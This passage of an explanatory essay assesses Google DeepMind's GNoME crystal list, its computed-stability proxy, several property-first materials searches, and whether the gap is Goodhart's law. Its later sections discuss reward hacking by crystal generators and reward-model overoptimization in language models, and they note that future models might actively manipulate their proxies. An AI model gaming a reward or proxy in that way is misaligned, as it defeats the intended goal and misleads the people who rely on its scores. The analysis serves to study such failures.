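Old records can also be valuable for their recipes, which a computed entry lacks. University of Chicago's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D materials* describes how Dmitri Talapin's team came across a forgotten 1986 paper by the chemist John Corbett on how to make a layered zirconium compound. The compound's structure is similar to that of MXenes, sheets of metal carbide or nitride a few atoms thick that researchers first identified in 2011. The team adapted Corbett's chemistry into a new way to make MXenes that Talapin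 says costs at least a hundred times less than traditional methods.

Another defence of GNoME is that its calculations are useful regardless of the list. Each DFT relaxation of a candidate produced energies and forces for a series of slightly different arrangements of the atoms, which Merchant and colleagues used to train a learned potential. The potential has to learn how atoms interact in general, so the forces in a crystal that will never exist are still valid training data, as are those in the artificially ordered rare-earth compounds.

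In one test, the team trained two potentials on simulations at 400 K and tested them on simulations at 1,000 K. The one that had first been trained on GNoME's data did better than the one trained from scratch, even when both were trained on more than 1,000 structures of the test compound. With no training on the compound, the GNoME potential beat one trained on hundreds of its structures. In another test, the team simulated 623 unfamiliar compositions and classified them as very fast ion conductors or not. The errors, measured against simulations that used DFT directly, fell steadily as the amount of GNoME training data grew.

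Like other learned potentials, these can be no more accurate than DFT, so their predictions do not replace measurements. But they could make some corrections to the list, such as checks for disorder, computationally practical.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It said the research offered orders of magnitude more candidate materials than science had known, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of them. It also said it had intended many of the crystals to have known structures with different elements. The company conceded part of the critics' point by using the more careful phrase "candidate materials" where the paper says "stable materials." "Orders of magnitude" is less careful, because the number of stable crystals rose about ninefold, from 48,000 to 421,000. Even the 2.2 million structures below the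 old hull are about 46 times the earlier total.

### Searches that began with a property or a structure

Some other groups chose the property or structure they wanted first, then measured samples. Their results are modest, but they provide evidence of function, which GNoME's list does not.

One such search was for superconductors with a kagome lattice, in which metal atoms form sheets of corner-sharing triangles. This geometry can give many electrons nearly the same energy, which favours superconductivity. The search started from LaRu3Si2, a kagome metal that superconducts below about 7 K. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers used machine learning and DFT to screen the whole family of compounds with the same 1:3:2 ratio. They predicted that YRu3B2 would superconduct, then melted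 the elements together in an electric arc, confirmed the structure with X-rays and cooled the sample.

YRu3B2 became superconducting at 0.81 K, compared with a predicted 3.37 K, and LuRu3B2 at 0.95 K, compared with a predicted 1.88 K. Magnetic measurements showed that almost all of each sample was superconducting, which rules out a small impurity as the cause. But both compounds must be cooled well below 4.2 K, the boiling point of liquid helium, and the Polish technology site Chip.pl noted that the temperatures themselves are no breakthrough.

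The screening had passed over LuRu3B2 because its calculated vibrations suggested that the structure might be unstable at low temperature. The team made it anyway, and it became superconducting at a slightly higher temperature than the compound the screening had selected.

In *YRu3B2* (2025), Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues independently found superconductivity in the same compound, at 0.63 K. They were following up a different machine-learning study, which had predicted 2.1 K. Other chemists had already reported the compound's structure, so the discovery was a new property of a known compound. Physicists had also known since 1980 that the related ThRu3B2 superconducts below 1.6 to 1.8 K.

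Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes*, searched databases for compounds with the layered structure of MXenes. They suspected that chemists had made such compounds long before anyone used the name. From the Materials Project and the OQMD they took 541 crystals with three suitable elements in the ratio 2:1:2. A classifier trained on 1,050 labelled structures gave 270 of them a probability above 0.8 of being layered MXenes. The team kept the 50 that someone had made, according to database labels and the literature. Researchers had already recognised 12 of these as MXenes, and the team called the other 38 their "Treasure Chest".

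The 38 compounds are less varied than they seem, because 16 are oxysulfides that differ only in the metal. Chemists had not forgotten all of them, since yttrium oxysulfide provided the red in colour televisions and gadolinium oxysulfide is a standard phosphor in X-ray screens. The team's discovery was that these compounds share a structure with MXenes.

The team then remade five of the 50 by a fast method. For Y2CF2, they mixed yttrium with PTFE, the polymer sold as Teflon, and ignited the mixture with a hot tungsten coil for about five seconds. The reaction then sustained itself and finished within about five minutes, including cooling. The first samples were about 60 per cent pure because some of the yttrium formed YF3 instead. Adding extra carbon raised the purity to about 90 per cent. Y2CF2 is a semiconductor, with a measured band gap of 2.09 eV, close to the calculated 1.96 eV. The team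 also made 11 new MXenes containing rare earths, and calculated the properties of 26 more that they did not make.

These counts come from a preprint of August 2026. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial rescató del olvido 33 materiales* (2026), a news report on the version that *Science* published in October, gives 56 matches, 33 of them unrecognised, and seven remade compounds. It also reports that the team measured magnetic order in the holmium compounds, with the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms pointing in opposite directions. Infobae stresses that the study does not prove any immediate application. Another group had also made rare-earth MXenes, publishing semiconducting and ferromagnetic ones in *Nature* on 22 July, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026).

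The MXene search supports the case for large databases, since it could not have worked without them. But it only considered compounds that somebody had already made, which would have excluded almost every crystal on GNoME's list. A similar search for magnets also relied on known compounds. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials* reports a database of 67,573 entries on magnetic materials, including 25 compounds that nobody had recognised as staying magnetic at high temperatures.

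Designing a material for a target property does not guarantee a better material. Zeni and colleagues asked MatterGen for crystals with a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, but their sample of TaCr2O6 reached only about 169 GPa. The compound also belongs to a solid solution that chemists already knew.

### Why usefulness has no single score

Researchers can rank all crystals by energy above the hull because the same criterion applies to each one, but the criteria for usefulness depend on the application. A solid electrolyte must conduct ions and block electrons, while an electrode must conduct both. A crystal that is unsuitable for one purpose may therefore be ideal for another. A single purpose may also require properties that conflict, as conductivity and resistance to breakdown do in electrolytes.

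Calculations also predict some properties much better than others:

| Compound | Property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2CF2 | Band gap | 1.96 eV | 2.09 eV |
| LuRu3B2 | Superconducting temperature | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |
| YRu3B2, Albu Mustaf and colleagues | Superconducting temperature | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| YRu3B2, Winiarski and colleagues | Superconducting temperature | 2.12 K | 0.63 K |

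The McMillan formula, which both groups used in their analysis, helps explain the large errors for superconductors. It gives the critical temperature as

T_c = (θ/1.45) exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

where θ, the Debye temperature, reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, μ is the strength of the repulsion between electrons, and λ is how strongly the vibrations bind electrons into pairs. For YRu3B2, Albu Mustaf and colleagues inferred a λ of 0.44 from their measurements and calculated 0.477 with DFT, a difference of 8 per cent. With their values of 284 K for θ and 0.13 for μ, the formula gives about 0.84 K for the first λ and 1.35 K for the second. A small error in λ therefore changes the predicted temperature by about 60 per cent.

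Machine learning could in principle predict properties directly, but it must be trained on measurements, and Department of Energy figures show that few exist.

Some useful properties also depend on more than the crystal. In November 2026, Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up that develops materials for computer chips, offered $1 million in prizes for solving five problems in materials science. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* lists them:

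- a theory of superconductivity in cuprates, the copper oxides that superconduct at unusually high temperatures
- a method for predicting the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, which nearly all chips contain
- a method for relating a solid's grain structure to how it conducts heat
- a theory of why light changes the behaviour of materials
- a better version of DFT

The silicon and heat problems concern boundaries between solids or between grains. Each entry in GNoME's list describes a perfect crystal that repeats forever, without boundaries, so it doesn't show these properties. The DFT problem concerns the method used to calculate every energy on the hull.

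Advaith Sridhar, one of the company's founders, told Fernholz in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that problems are harder to specify in materials science than in mathematics, where a precise definition can lead to a yes-or-no answer. The company recruited academics to define the five problems. Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million* reports that the company will pay only for solutions that meet set scientific criteria, and that the largest prize, $400,000, is for the cuprates. Before the launch, the company let AI agents work on each problem for several days, and they made little progress. This is weak evidence about AI's limits, because the company ran the test itself and chose problems that experts had failed to solve. The need for a panel of experts to write the criteria is better evidence that usefulness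 is hard to score automatically.

Scoring is easier once someone has chosen an application. Business Standard's *AI materials startup Discovered Materials raises $9 million seed round* reports that the company has released Material Discovery Bench, a test of how well AI agents solve problems involving semiconductor materials. Akash Ramdas, the other founder, says the company took three months to make heat-conducting materials that match products large chemical companies had spent years developing. The announcement gives no measurements to support this. Sridhar told Fernholz that he expects the company to find industrially useful materials within a year.

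## Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law

Developers judge crystal-finding systems by computed stability because a program can calculate it for any ordered crystal, and no comparable score exists for synthesis or usefulness. But many of the crystals that pass are probably disordered, closely related to known compounds, or of no use. Goodhart's law is a common explanation for this kind of gap between a measure and its goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later and better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

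### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that people have used the law so broadly that its meaning is ambiguous, and they narrow it to cases in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, someone wants a high value of the goal, G, but can observe only the proxy, M, and so accepts every option for which M exceeds a threshold. GNoME fits this model well, since the options are candidate crystals and the threshold is the convex hull.

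They distinguish four variants:

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting high values of the proxy also selects lucky noise, so the chosen options are worse than they look.
- *Extremal.* Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Either the relationship was a simplification that worked only in the familiar range, or different rules apply beyond some boundary.
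- *Causal.* Someone intervenes on the proxy, or on whatever connects it to the goal, and the intervention breaks the connection. A teacher who raises the grades does not raise the learning.
- *Adversarial.* Another agent with its own goals takes advantage of the proxy. In the standard story, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional variant appears even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose the true energies of a family of candidates average 40 meV/atom above the hull, with a standard deviation of 30, and DFT adds random errors with a standard deviation of 20. If DFT places one candidate 10 meV/atom below the hull, the best estimate of its true energy is

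40 + [30² / (30² + 20²)] × (−10 − 40) ≈ 5 meV/atom

above the hull. With normal distributions, the chance that it is really stable is only about 37 per cent.

This correction applies Bayes' rule, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat. The paper compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because nothing in the familiar range indicates that they will occur.

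### The argument in four premises

The argument that GNoME is an instance of Goodhart's law needs four premises:

1. Computed stability stood in for something else that people wanted.
2. The search selected crystals for computed stability.
3. This selection favoured crystals for which computed stability is a poor guide.
4. The developers reported the number of stable crystals as if it measured what people wanted.

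Cheetham and Seshadri supplied much of the evidence for the argument, but they do not mention Goodhart's law. Prakash and colleagues come closer, describing their own generator's behaviour as reward hacking, the usual machine learning term for getting a high score without achieving the intended result. They do not apply the term to GNoME.

Metni and colleagues call computed stability a "proxy" and describe a low energy above the hull as necessary but not sufficient for synthesis. "Necessary" is a little too strong, since chemists have made many compounds far above the hull. Merchant and colleagues open their abstract with the breakthroughs that "novel functional materials" make possible, so their goal was also more than computed stability. The DFT results were not a proxy for the developers of learned potentials trained on GNoME's data, however, because those developers wanted the DFT energies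 and forces themselves.

The structural pipeline alone produced more than a billion candidates, and the final list has 381,000 crystals, so at most about one candidate in 2,600 survived. That is heavy selection for computed stability, but of a fairly mild kind, because a crystal 1 meV/atom below the hull counted as much as one 100 meV/atom below it. The search therefore did not reward extreme values, though it did build on its successes by using the stable crystals found in each round as parents in the next.

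The argument depends on the premise that selection led to poorly tracked crystals. This premise is the hardest to establish, but there is good reason to expect it to hold. Park and Walsh describe a "novelty-stability dilemma", in which compounds unlike known ones tend to be unstable and stable ones tend to resemble known compounds. *Crys-JEPA* (2026) reports the same trade-off among ten generators trained on MP-20. Models that produced more novel crystals tended to produce less stable ones, and even small departures from the training data reduced stability.

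Prakash and colleagues found this trade-off when they picked the most stable crystals from their untrained model's output. The metastable share rose from 27 to 66 per cent, while the novel share fell from 82 to 12 per cent.

GNoME could not fill its list with known compounds because its developers had excluded those formulas. The easiest way to find a new formula with a low energy is then to swap nearly identical elements. An ordered crystal such as DyHo2Rh9 has almost the same energy as a mixture of DyRh3 and HoRh3, so a tiny difference determines whether its energy is higher or lower than the mixture's. If the sign of that difference were random, about half of the 210 formulas that pairs of lanthanides can form with rhodium in this structure would have lower energies than their mixtures. Each of these would count towards the total as much as an entirely new phase, provided that no other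 compound made it unstable.

The list fits this reasoning. Most of it came from partial substitution, low-symmetry space groups are heavily over-represented, and Jakob and colleagues' classifier predicted disorder in most of the expanded version. Merchant and colleagues did guard against one form of the problem, the selection of crystals that looked stable only because of errors in the functional. In their r²SCAN check, GNoME's crystals did only slightly worse than the Materials Project's, so this was not a large part of the problem.

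Nobody has shown that the quality of the hits fell from one round to the next, which would be direct evidence that the optimisation lowered it. The premise is therefore well supported as a description of the list, but only plausible as an explanation of how the list came about.

DeepMind's descriptions of the materials varied. 404 Media quotes its announcement of "380,000 stable materials that could power future technologies", and the paper's abstract refers to "stable materials known to humanity". But according to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, the company also said it "predicts" that the materials it contributed to the Materials Project are stable, and the paper lists synthesizability as an open problem. The premise holds for the headlines and for parts of the paper. Goodhart's law does not require it, because a measure can lose its connection to a goal even if everyone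 describes the measure accurately. But the reporting affects how much harm follows, since readers who know that 381,000 is a count of DFT results at absolute zero are unlikely to be misled by it.

### Sorting the faults by variant

The known faults in computed stability belong to different variants, so no single remedy would deal with all of them.

| Fault | Variant | What broke |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals whose energy DFT happens to underestimate | Regressional | Selection favoured lucky errors |
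| Similar metals placed on separate sites | Extremal (a boundary) | Ordered energies predict little once heat can mix the metals |
| A large excess of fluorine, as in TbSmF30 | Extremal (a simplification) | An error that is small in ordinary fluorides became large |
| Many formulas made from interchangeable elements | Causal | A new formula no longer implied a new phase |
| Generators drifting to chemistries with few known competitors | Closest to adversarial | Training changed a condition that developers had taken for granted |

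Site disorder adds entropy worth about 60 meV per shared position when two metals mix in equal amounts at 1,000 K. DFT is a poor guide to ordered structures unless they are lower in energy than the random mixture by more than this, and partial substitution produced many crystals that are only slightly lower in energy.

The effect of an error in the energy of fluorine gas depends on how much excess fluorine a compound contains. An error large enough to make TbSmF30 look 15 meV/atom too stable would make TbF4 look only 4 meV/atom too stable, because just one in five of TbF4's atoms would end up in the gas if it decomposed. A chemist working with ordinary fluorides could ignore the error. The usual rules of charge balance would have kept a search away from compositions like TbSmF30, but GNoME's developers had loosened or removed them. The gas energy is only a suspected cause of this entry, so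 the entry's place in the table is provisional.

Interchangeable elements cause two separate problems. They lead to the wrong atomic arrangement, which is the disorder problem again, and they inflate the count of discoveries, which is a causal failure. In the experimental literature, a new formula is evidence of a new phase because a chemist normally reports the formula after making and examining a sample. A program that writes formulas raises the count without that step. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, a term that covers anyone who sets the value of a measure without affecting the goal, regardless of intent.

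The adversarial variant fits GNoME worst. Manheim and Garrabrant say a cobra effect occurs when an agent responds to an incentive by changing a factor that was constant or unobserved when the incentive was designed. Prakash and colleagues' experiments show this pattern, although a generator has no goals of its own and so is not an adversary. The factor that changed was the number of known phases in the comparison. Before they penalised single-element crystals, training raised the share of outputs with fewer than 12 reference phases from 19 to 58 per cent. By the end, 63 per cent of the crystals that passed as metastable, unique and novel belonged to this group, compared with 22 per cent for the untrained model.

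The damage also depended on how much freedom the optimisation had. Chemeleon2 turns its internal representation into atoms with a fixed component, which was trained on known crystals and rarely produces a single element. Only 9 of Chemeleon2's 915 successes, about 1 per cent, had this fault. When Prakash and colleagues used the same reward to train their own generator, which chooses elements directly, the figure was 4.1 or 7.5 per cent, depending on whether they relaxed the crystals before scoring them. GNoME's developers also gave their search more freedom when they loosened the chemical rules it followed.

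People can exploit these measures too. The documentation of matbench-genmetrics, a software package for benchmarking crystal generators, warns that single metrics "can be 'hacked' in some sense". A developer could get a perfect novelty score with varied nonsense structures, or a high validity score by submitting the training structures. The documentation recommends applying several criteria at once, which helps, but the single-element crystals passed a combined test of stability, uniqueness and novelty.

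### An example of a wider search

The same search can look like both a success and a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary chemistry yields 10,000 candidates that pass the stability test, and that chemists could make 60 per cent of them with the predicted structure. Combinations of interchangeable elements yield another 1,000, of which chemists could make 5 per cent as predicted. The developers then widen the search, and the number of passing candidates with interchangeable elements rises to 300,000.

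| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, ordinary chemistry | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pass, interchangeable elements | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| All that pass | 11,000 | 310,000 |
| Makeable, ordinary chemistry | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Makeable, interchangeable elements | 50 | 15,000 |
| All makeable | 6,050 | 21,000 |
| Makeable share of those that pass | 55 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Average attempts per success | 1.8 | 14.8 |

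The number of passing candidates rises 28-fold and the number of makeable ones 3.5-fold. A defender can point to the 14,950 additional compounds that chemists could make, and a critic to the fall in the share of passing candidates that are makeable, from more than half to about one in 15.

The test was as good as before for each kind of chemistry, at 60 and 5 per cent, but the mixture of the two changed. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition concerns the relationship between proxy and goal among the options selected, so the example would count as an extremal failure, although no individual crystal became harder to make.

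The widening makes more work for whoever has to check the candidates. A laboratory that can make 100 attempts and picks at random would succeed about 55 times before the widening and 7 times after it. If its chemists can recognise interchangeable elements, they can set those candidates aside and succeed about 60 times, so the longer list does them no harm. Cheetham and Seshadri consider this sorting impractical by hand for almost 400,000 compositions, but the developers could have done it by computer before publishing.

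Adding compounds to a list can never reduce the number of makeable ones on it, but changing what a generator produces can. Suppose a model produces 11,000 passing crystals however it is trained. If training shifts its output to the mixture in the "after" column, the number of makeable crystals falls from 6,050 to about 745. Reinforcement learning on stability therefore carries a risk that a filter mostly avoids. GNoME did not avoid it completely, because its developers had limited compute for DFT, and each calculation on a pair of rare earths used compute that could have gone to another candidate.

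### Other readings of the same facts

Someone who accepts all these facts can still deny that Goodhart's law is the right name for them.

*Ordinary false positives.* When successes are rare among the candidates, more of those that pass any screen will be false positives. Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of makeable compounds and 5 per cent of the others. If one candidate in 10 is makeable, 68 per cent of those that pass will be makeable. If one in 100 is makeable, the same test gives 16 per cent. Riebesell and colleagues measured a related effect among crystals near the hull. On this reading, GNoME needs a second test, and its false positives can be explained without a special theory.

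This argument is right about the arithmetic, and the invented example partly illustrates it. But false positives in a good screen are scattered, so an independent repeat of the test would catch many of them. GNoME's doubtful entries are concentrated in kinds of chemistry that an expert can identify in advance. Repeating the DFT calculation for TbSmSeO2 with a better functional would still leave out the entropy that mixes terbium and samarium.

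One reading is that GNoME produced a fair result that was oversold. Its developers set out to find crystals on the DFT hull and found them, so on this reading the faults lie in the press release and the word "materials". Cheetham and Seshadri partly agree, writing that the credible compositions give them confidence that "the underlying approach is sound". If everyone had called the list a set of computed phases at absolute zero, there would have been much less to criticise. But better wording would not have told users which entries were probably disordered or duplicated a known phase, and a chemist needs to know both before choosing one to make.

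Goodhart's law requires that optimization weakened the relationship between computed stability and what it was meant to indicate, and perhaps that relationship was never strong. Disorder also affected the A-Lab's targets and those of Di Gianluca and colleagues, all of which came from databases other than GNoME's, so a large part of the problem existed without GNoME.

Goodhart's law is the most serious rival explanation, though it accounts for only part of the evidence. Jakob and colleagues' classifier flagged disorder about twice as often in GNoME's list as among the Materials Project's unmatched entries. Some of the increase comes from GNoME's compounds containing more elements, but the wider search brought in those compounds. The older databases are an imperfect baseline because many of their hypothetical entries also came from searches for low-energy substitutions. The evidence is consistent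 with computed stability already being a weak proxy for disordered chemistry and the wider search greatly increasing the share of candidates from that chemistry. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law describes this reasonably well.

### What data would decide

The most informative experiment would be to try to make a random sample of entries from each of GNoME's search routes (full substitution, partial substitution and random structures for new formulas). The researchers would need to fix the list of targets and the number of recipes per target in advance, and publish every outcome. They should record separately whether each attempt produced the predicted structure, a disordered version of it, a different phase or nothing useful, because the two sides in the A-Lab dispute disagreed about which of these counts as success.

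The competing explanations predict different results:

- If these are ordinary false positives, success rates should be similar for all three routes, and most failures should lie close to the hull.
- If the gap is older than GNoME, its entries should do about as well as hypothetical entries in older databases with the same number of elements.
- If optimisation caused the damage, success should fall from the early rounds to the late ones, and should be lowest where the developers had relaxed the rules of chemistry.

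Overselling makes no prediction of its own, since it concerns only the reporting.

The number of trials needed depends on the size of the difference. About 15 targets per group would usually be enough to distinguish success rates of 55 and 7 per cent, as in the invented example. Distinguishing 30 from 15 per cent would take about 120 per group, or 360 for the three routes. The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days, so at that pace 360 would take about 15 weeks. In practice it would take longer, because many of GNoME's crystals are alloys or contain elements that the A-Lab's team avoided.

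The experiment also needs a control group of crystals that the search rejected, such as those 50 to 150 meV/atom above the hull. If chemists could make those as often as the selected ones, computed stability would be a poor proxy everywhere, and the argument over Goodhart's law would hardly matter. Thermodynamic limits can't replace such trials, since Schlesinger and colleagues warn that their limits are not strict cut-offs in either direction.

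A much easier test, done on a computer, would be to apply the disorder classifier to the stable crystals from each of GNoME's six rounds. A steady rise in the share flagged would be evidence of drift under optimisation, while a high and constant share would suggest that the problem came from the databases and the substitution method. The test requires GNoME's search paths, which Google DeepMind still listed as upcoming in mid-2025.

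### Comparison with other AI systems

Developers of language models met the same problem earlier and have measured it more precisely. People can't grade millions of answers, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this optimisation goes too far. They used one large, fixed reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

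The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they optimised by generating several answers and keeping the best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted constants. With α = 2 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 10 and is back to zero at d = 20. Prakash and colleagues cite this work for the claim that reward hacking grows with optimisation pressure.

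In later theory, the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same simple model as the regressional variant, in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is only a weak Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough, the law becomes strong, and among the highest-scoring options, higher scores go with lower values of the goal.

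A hypothetical example with crystals shows the difference. Suppose the true stabilities of 10,000 candidates vary by a few tens of meV/atom, and a learned potential fails on ten of them, placing each 1,000 meV/atom below the hull. These failures make up 1 per cent of the best 1,000 candidates but all of the best ten. A researcher who accepts everything below a threshold will barely notice them, while an algorithm that maximizes the score will return little else. This resembles what happened when Prakash and colleagues rewarded low energy without a limit and the generator moved to lithium–oxygen compositions that the potential misjudged.

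Besides capping the credit at the hull, they gave the lowest reward to any crystal more than 100 meV/atom below it, on the grounds that such a value indicates a failure of the potential. The developers of *CrystalReasoner* (2026) made the opposite choice. For a crystal with energy E above the hull and a fixed scale E₀, their reward is

1 − E/(2E₀) for E up to E₀, and E₀/(2E) above it

A crystal on the hull earns 1, one at E₀ earns 0.5, and one at 3E₀ earns about 0.17. Below the hull the reward rises above 1 and keeps growing, because a crystal predicted to lie there is "exactly the outcome the objective is meant to encourage". They had rejected a simpler reward partly because a single outlier could dominate a training group, but an outlier far below the hull could still do so with this one. There is a reason for each choice, since a crystal predicted to lie far below the hull is either the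 best discovery in the batch or the worst error. Prakash and colleagues' rule is safer when a learned potential is the only test of stability.

GNoME resembles these systems because it relied on a chain of proxies. Its networks approximated DFT, which was itself a proxy for laboratory results. The networks' errors are comparable to those of a learned reward model, and GNoME handled them well by checking predictions against DFT in every round. Its loop had no similar check against experiment. Gao and colleagues could find the point where their gold score began to fall because they could compute it at will, but in materials discovery the gold score requires a synthesis attempt.

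The comparison fails because the developers trained GNoME's networks to predict energies accurately and never rewarded them for finding many stable crystals. The networks had no model of the chemists who would judge the results and could not influence the DFT calculations. Gao and colleagues reserve the adversarial variant for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to do this, but expected that later ones might be. GNoME was a filter, and its faults came from what its developers put into it and what they left out of the test.

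This difference also affects how hard the faults are to repair. Prakash and colleagues had to revise their reward repeatedly, because each time they closed one gap, training led the model to another. Removing the ordered mixtures of rare earths from GNoME's published list, by contrast, leaves the other entries unchanged. The difficulty could return only if developers built the filter into a new search and kept using the remaining materials as parents for new candidates. The search might then fill up with mixtures of the next most similar elements, which the filter had missed.
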